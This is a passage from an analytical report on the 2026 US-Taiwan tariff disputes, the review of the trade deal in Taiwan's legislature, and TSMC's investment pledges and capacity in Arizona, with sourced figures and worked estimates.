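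The second investigation concerned excess manufacturing capacity. On 25 November, USTR (2026) determined that the practices of 14 economies were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. For Taiwan, it proposed a duty of up to 15 percent, again including ordinary duty, to replace the 10 percent duty. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) reported that semiconductors would be exempt. The public can comment until 5 January 2027, and a hearing opens on 25 January.

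For a Taiwanese product with an ordinary duty of 4 percent, and no exemption, the successive rules work out as follows.

| Rule | How it combines with ordinary duty | Total duty |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal tariff from August 2025 | 20 percent on top | 24 percent |
| Rate agreed on 12 February 2026 | 15 percent in total | 15 percent |
| Section 122 duty, until 24 July 2026 | 10 percent on top | 14 percent |
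| Section 301 duty, since 24 July 2026 | 10 percent in total | 10 percent |
| Section 301 proposal of 25 November 2026 | up to 15 percent in total | up to 15 percent |

Taiwan's traditional exporters thus face a lower tariff than their government negotiated, and the November proposal would raise it back to the negotiated rate. Cheng still presented 15 percent as the goal because it would put Taiwan level with Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

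The proposal also allows for a higher rate. If USTR is dissatisfied with its consultations with Taiwan or with Taiwan's commitments, it would consider 25 percent on all Taiwanese products, less the existing Section 301 duty. Taiwan's cabinet disclosed this alternative and said it was sure that both sides would keep to 15 percent. The higher rate is consistent with *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, which describes headline rates of 20 to 40 percent, with lower caps for countries that have trade deals or are still negotiating them. India's rate would be 17 percent with a deal and 25 percent without one, and Vietnam's would be 20 or 35 percent. A deal therefore still seems to have some value after the ruling, even though the tariff it was meant to reduce is gone.

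USTR's complaints about Taiwan seem inconsistent with the memorandum. According to Newtalk, they include state-led industrial clusters and special financing for industry. In January, the Commerce Department had welcomed Taiwan's offer of industrial parks and $250 billion in state-backed credit, on condition that the factories were in America.

### Approval in Taiwan's legislature

The reciprocal trade agreement can't take effect until the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, approves it. The opposition KMT and Taiwan People's Party (TPP) hold a majority there. US negotiators at first wanted to wait for the vote before lowering tariffs, but Cheng persuaded them to start earlier, according to Taiwan News. Before the Supreme Court ruled, legislators expected to begin their review on 12 March, the Taipei Times reported.

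They have not begun. On 3 March the premier, Cho Jung-tai, was waiting for Washington to officially confirm the agreement's status, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026). On 26 November Cheng said the government would submit the agreement and the memorandum together once the United States had finished the excess-capacity process and Taiwan had confirmed its 15 percent rate, Newtalk reported. She expected the American decision in January or February 2027, according to 東森美洲電視's *美對台301關稅待定案！* (2026), so the legislature is unlikely to see either text before then. Duty-free entry for American cars will take even longer, because Taiwan must also amend its tariff law after the agreement takes effect.

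The KMT's main objection is that Taiwan got the 15 percent rate by agreeing to move high-value industry and its jobs to the United States. Its spokesman, Niu Hsu-ting, brought up Cheng's earlier refusal of a 50-50 split, the Taipei Times reported. Cheng replied that the investment was "an extension and expansion of Taiwan's technology sector" and pointed out that output at home had grown while companies invested abroad. But Focus Taiwan noted that Taiwan's chipmakers, especially TSMC, have only recently begun to invest abroad, and that TSMC's plants in the United States and Japan bring in only a small part of its revenue. Past growth is therefore limited evidence of how the $250 billion investment will affect output at home.

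The opposition also objects to the terms and to how the government reached them. The KMT suspects concessions on food safety and drug approval, and the TPP complains that the government did not brief lawmakers fully, according to Taiwan News. Johnny Chiang, the KMT deputy speaker, demanded an assessment of the effects on industry and jobs and said the legislature would play "bad cop", according to TVBS News' *Opposition fires warning shot on Taiwan-U.S. trade pact* (2026). President Lai replied that the deal was a breakthrough that cut the average tariff to 12.33 percent and secured favourable treatment under Section 232. His reply does not address the complaint about secrecy. Cheng now promises to send the memorandum to the legislature along with the agreement, which would partly address it.

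Niu's complaint about timing looks stronger now than when he made it. In January he said the government should have negotiated more cautiously while the Supreme Court was still considering Trump's tariffs, according to Focus Taiwan. Five weeks later the court struck them down. But Taiwan has not yet opened its market under the agreement, so it has lost little there by waiting for American procedures.

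Supporters of the deal worry more about delay or rejection by the legislature. The head of Taiwan's General Chamber of Commerce urged quick approval. Michelle Lin, a DPP legislator, cited Trump's threat of new tariffs on South Korea and warned in Taiwan News that the opposition would be to blame if obstruction pushed the tariff back up to 25 percent. The court has since struck down the tariff Lin had in mind. But academics told the *Liberty Times* (2026) in June that Section 301 duties have no legal ceiling, and USTR's November proposal includes a 25 percent rate for Taiwan if its commitments fall short.

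## How much chipmaking is moving to Arizona, January to December 2026

The two governments disagree about what Taiwan committed to, so they have no agreed measure of whether it is falling short. Lutnick says the January deal called for Taiwan to move 40 percent of its chip production to the United States. Neither government's summary of the memorandum includes that target, and Cheng has called it impossible. As of December 2026, TSMC has one fab in production in Arizona, which probably brings in about 3 percent of the company's revenue.

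### Forty percent of what

Lutnick applied the 40 percent figure to several different totals in 2026. In January he applied it to Taiwan's entire chip supply chain and production. On CNBC on 2 September he said "Taiwan will bring 40% of their chip production to America", in a clip TaiwanPlus broadcast. In the same interview he said the US share of world production was below 2 percent when Trump took office, was heading toward 40 and could reach 50 by the end of Trump's second term, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026). In Phoenix on 4 December he gave the same percentages as shares of the cutting-edge chips Americans use, The Independent reported.

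The version about world production can't be right for chips in general, because the United States already makes 10 to 12 percent of them. The other two versions describe very different amounts. In the earlier invented example, Americans use 100 advanced chips a year and Taiwan makes 400. Forty percent of American use is 40 chips, while 40 percent of Taiwan's production is 160, more than Americans use in total.

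Cheng said in February that the 40 percent goal was "impossible" and that she had "told the US side very clearly", according to the Taipei Times. After the September interview, TaiwanPlus asked trade officials in Taipei whether Taiwan had agreed to move 40 percent of production, but got no reply before going on air. Cheng's refusal doesn't conflict with the Phoenix version, because she had accepted in October 2025 that Washington wanted enough capacity for its own needs.

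### The new pledges of July and September

On 16 July TSMC added $100 billion to the $165 billion it had already pledged. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the money would pay for several more fabs for 2-nanometre and newer chips, as well as advanced packaging plants (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Asked how many, Wei said "four or more" and confirmed that this included packaging. Fortune (2026) and the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* overstated the pledge by describing all four as chip fabs. The four additions bring the total to twelve facilities.

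Wei gave analysts no firm schedule. He said TSMC had a plan, but its pace would depend on the market and customers' needs. The $100 billion is therefore a statement of intent, and TSMC could spend it more slowly if demand weakened.

The U.S. Department of Commerce called the investment "a result of the historic deal" of January. In the same press release, Wei thanked the administration for its support but said the investment was "to support the strong multi-year demand from our leading U.S. customers". He didn't mention tariffs or the deal.

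Taiwanese companies other than TSMC plan to invest another $20 billion, the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said on 2 September. After an investment summit in the United States in May, his ministry had reassessed which companies might expand there. Lutnick put the coming announcement at $20 billion to $30 billion. The next day Kung said the $20 billion was part of the January deal, TaiwanPlus reported, so it counts toward the $250 billion that Taiwanese companies are supposed to invest.

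The July and September pledges total $120 billion, a little under half of the $250 billion target. If TSMC's older $165 billion pledge also counts, Taiwanese companies have already pledged $285 billion, which is more than the target.

### $265 billion or $365 billion

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December, with Trump present. Wei spoke of investing another $100 billion, and Trump concluded that the total was now $365 billion. According to *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026), Lutnick twice said $265 billion in his speech, until Trump leaned over and said "365" in his ear. Lutnick apologised and corrected himself.

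TSMC then said it had not increased its investment. A spokesperson said Wei had meant the $100 billion from July, and the company wrote that its official investment in Arizona "remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). When Reuters asked the White House about the difference, an official repeated the $365 billion figure. The White House used that figure again in a press release on 5 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026).

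TSMC's own announcement of the groundbreaking put its planned investment at $265 billion, according to 三立新聞網's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀* (2026). The planned number of facilities stayed at twelve, as it had been since July. Some early coverage presented the money as new, including Stimson's *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (2026) for Fox Business, which reported an additional pledge. The Independent also gave the higher total.

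The site of the new fab was also unsurprising. TSMC had bought a second large plot by early 2026, and Wei told shareholders in June that the two plots would be enough for the next ten years, according to Washinmura's *TSMC Chairman Wei Zhejia Addresses US Fab Progress, Competition, and More* (2026).

### What each plant makes, and when

Only the first fab makes chips for sale. The dates below come mainly from TSMC statements collected in GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) covers the fourth fab and the packaging plant. N4, N3 and N2 are TSMC's names for its 4-, 3- and 2-nanometre processes, and A16 and A14 are the processes that follow.

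| Plant | Process | Progress by December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | In production | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | Building complete since 2025 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Not announced | Early work since spring 2026 | No date |
| Fifth fab | A14, according to Trump | Groundbreaking on 4 December | No date |
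| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging for AI processors | Early work since spring 2026 | Before 2029 |

TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 but doesn't expect volume production there until at least two years later. First, it has to install the machines and get them to produce working chips reliably, and each customer has to test its designs on the new line. The company has already brought the production date forward from 2028. If the fifth fab takes as long as the first two, it will open around 2030 or later, after Trump has left office.

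The first fab already has large customers. Apple says the fab will make more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, GeekRadar reported, and 黃 writes that the site also makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors. AMD plans to make its sixth-generation EPYC server processors on the 2-nanometre line in Phoenix, but has given no date.

TSMC still has no working packaging plant in Phoenix, and packaging is scarce everywhere. Wei said in July that TSMC's capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and that he welcomed competitors' packaging to relieve the shortage. Qin and Yang (2026) report in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* that the company is meanwhile turning the small Taiwanese city of Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging bases. Much of the packaging work will remain in Taiwan even when Phoenix gets its first plant.

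### Arizona's share of TSMC's output

TSMC doesn't publish the current output of its Arizona fab, saying only that the campus will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. A rough starting estimate is the 20,000 wafers a month that the company planned in 2020, which is roughly consistent with Apple's figure of 100 million chips a year. If each wafer yields 600 good chips, which is realistic for phone processors, Apple's chips would need about 14,000 wafers a month, leaving some capacity for other customers.

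At an assumed price of $20,000 a wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would bring in $1.2 billion a quarter. TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $40.2 billion:

$$\frac{1.2}{40.2} \approx 3\%$$

Processes of 5 nanometres or smaller brought in 66 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue that quarter. Arizona's share of this leading-edge business is therefore around 4.5 percent. If the fab makes 30,000 wafers a month, the share is nearer 7 percent.

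For the completed site, TSMC expects Arizona to have about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips, according to the City of Phoenix. Its share of everything TSMC makes will be lower, because the company will still make many older chips, nearly all of them elsewhere. Suppose the newest processes bring in a fraction $s$ of TSMC's revenue by then, and Arizona has 5 percent of the rest. Arizona's share of the total is

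$$0.30\,s + 0.05\,(1 - s)$$

This gives about 18 percent if the newest processes bring in half of revenue and 25 percent if they bring in four fifths, both well short of 40 percent of Taiwan's production. To reach 40 percent for even the newest chips alone, Arizona would need about 50 percent more capacity than TSMC now plans, assuming Taiwan's capacity stays the same.

The version Lutnick gave in Phoenix is much easier to meet. If Americans use 60 percent of TSMC's newest chips and Arizona sells all its output to them, a 30 percent share of capacity covers half of American use. If they use 75 percent, it covers 40 percent. Nobody publishes the share Americans actually use, and it is hard to define because Apple sells phones with Arizona chips all over the world. Intel's and Samsung's American fabs would raise the US share.

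On the same assumptions, the first fab covers about 6 to 11 percent of current American use of leading-edge chips, up from under 2 percent. Of the later fabs, only the second has a firm date before Trump's term ends in January 2029. If it is of similar size, it would roughly double that share at most, because demand is also growing. TSMC alone does not look able to reach 40 percent by then.

### Keeping the newest processes in Taiwan

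The day after TSMC's July announcement, Taiwan's cabinet said that the company's most advanced technology would remain in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026) reported that the head of the American Institute in Taiwan saw the pledge as a sign of confidence in the US-Taiwan relationship.

Taiwanese officials have an "N-2" rule for overseas plants, which must be at least two generations behind the newest technology in Taiwan (N). The first Arizona fab meets this rule with N4, which belongs to the 5-nanometre family. TSMC's newest chips in volume production in Taiwan are 2-nanometre, and the generation in between is 3-nanometre.

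The later fabs are harder to fit within the rule. Arizona is due to start making 3-nanometre chips, only one generation behind 2-nanometre, in the second half of 2027. To satisfy the rule, TSMC would need to be making A16 chips in Taiwan by then, and officials would have to count A16 as a generation of its own. Whether A16 counts also matters for 2-nanometre (N2) chips in Arizona. TSMC plans to start making A14 chips in 2028 and describes A14 as a full step beyond N2, so N2 would be just one generation behind A14 if A16 doesn't count.

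A strict count by officials could delay the third fab, while a loose one would let TSMC keep roughly to its published schedule. Either way, the rule allows Arizona 30 percent of 2-nanometre and newer capacity eventually, because it limits how new a process abroad can be, not how many wafers a plant makes.

### Costs, workers, water and power

TSMC expects its overseas fabs in Arizona, Japan and elsewhere to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. At second-quarter revenue, the initial reduction equals $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter. TSMC can afford this, since its gross margin was 67.7 percent, but building abroad still costs the company money even with strong demand and American subsidies.

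TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona. Wei said in December that the expansion should create 18,000 new jobs at the company, 20,000 indirect jobs and 40,000 construction jobs, Reuters reported. The White House promised more than 100,000 direct jobs, but Wei's figures for company and construction jobs total 58,000. Adding 18,000 jobs would increase TSMC's Arizona workforce about sixfold. TSMC offers free training for technicians and doesn't require them to have a degree.

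Water should become less of a constraint after 2028, when TSMC expects to finish a plant that will let it recycle at least 90 percent of its industrial water. At 2,200 gallons a wafer, a fab making 20,000 wafers a month needs about 1.5 million gallons a day. Recycling 90 percent would cut its need for fresh water to about 150,000 gallons a day. But the second fab is due to open before the recycling plant, so demand for fresh water may rise first.

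There is less evidence on electricity. A large fab can use up to 100 megawatts, so the six fabs in the original plan could need 600 megawatts, before counting packaging or the July additions. When TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion, he was talking about the supply of chipmaking machines. For now, the long time it takes to build and equip a fab is a better-documented limit than water or electricity.

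### AI demand or tariffs

TSMC was preparing to expand in Arizona before the January deal. According to AZ Big Media, Wei said in October 2025 that the company would bring 2-nanometre and newer processes there sooner because of "strong AI-related demand from our customers". TSMC was also close to buying the second plot. SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* presented this as a sign that TSMC would go beyond its existing pledge, three months before the memorandum and nine months before the additional $100 billion.

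TSMC is also expanding quickly in places where it gets no relief from American tariffs. It is building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan and adding 3-nanometre fabs in Taiwan and Japan as well as Arizona. The company normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but Wei made an exception for 3-nanometre because of AI demand, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). In July TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from an initial $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Wei said the main reason was demand, which he described as "all AI related, everything", followed by higher prices for machines. Kung also gave demand as the main reason for the other companies' $20 billion.

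This explains why TSMC needs more fabs, but not why it puts them in Phoenix, where they lower its margins. Customers want some American production, and tariffs may be part of the reason. The threat of a chip tariff dates from April 2025, so it could have influenced even the plans TSMC announced that October. Lutnick's promised exemption for companies building in the United States gives TSMC and its customers a reason to choose Arizona even before any broad tariff exists.

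Subsidies matter too. Congress raised the CHIPS Act tax credit to 35 percent in July 2025 but kept the condition that construction begin by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab less than four weeks before that deadline. On $100 billion of qualifying spending, the credit would be worth $35 billion, about five times TSMC's CHIPS grants.

AI demand can therefore explain most of the growth in TSMC's spending, while tariffs, subsidies and customers' wish for a second location help explain why some of it goes to Arizona. The January deal itself seems to have had little effect. In 2025, when TSMC planned six fabs in Arizona, it already expected the state to have about 30 percent of its 2-nanometre and newer capacity, and the City of Phoenix gave the same figure after the July expansion. If that figure is current, Arizona is growing at about the same rate as the rest of TSMC's most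 advanced capacity, and the deal has not increased the US share.
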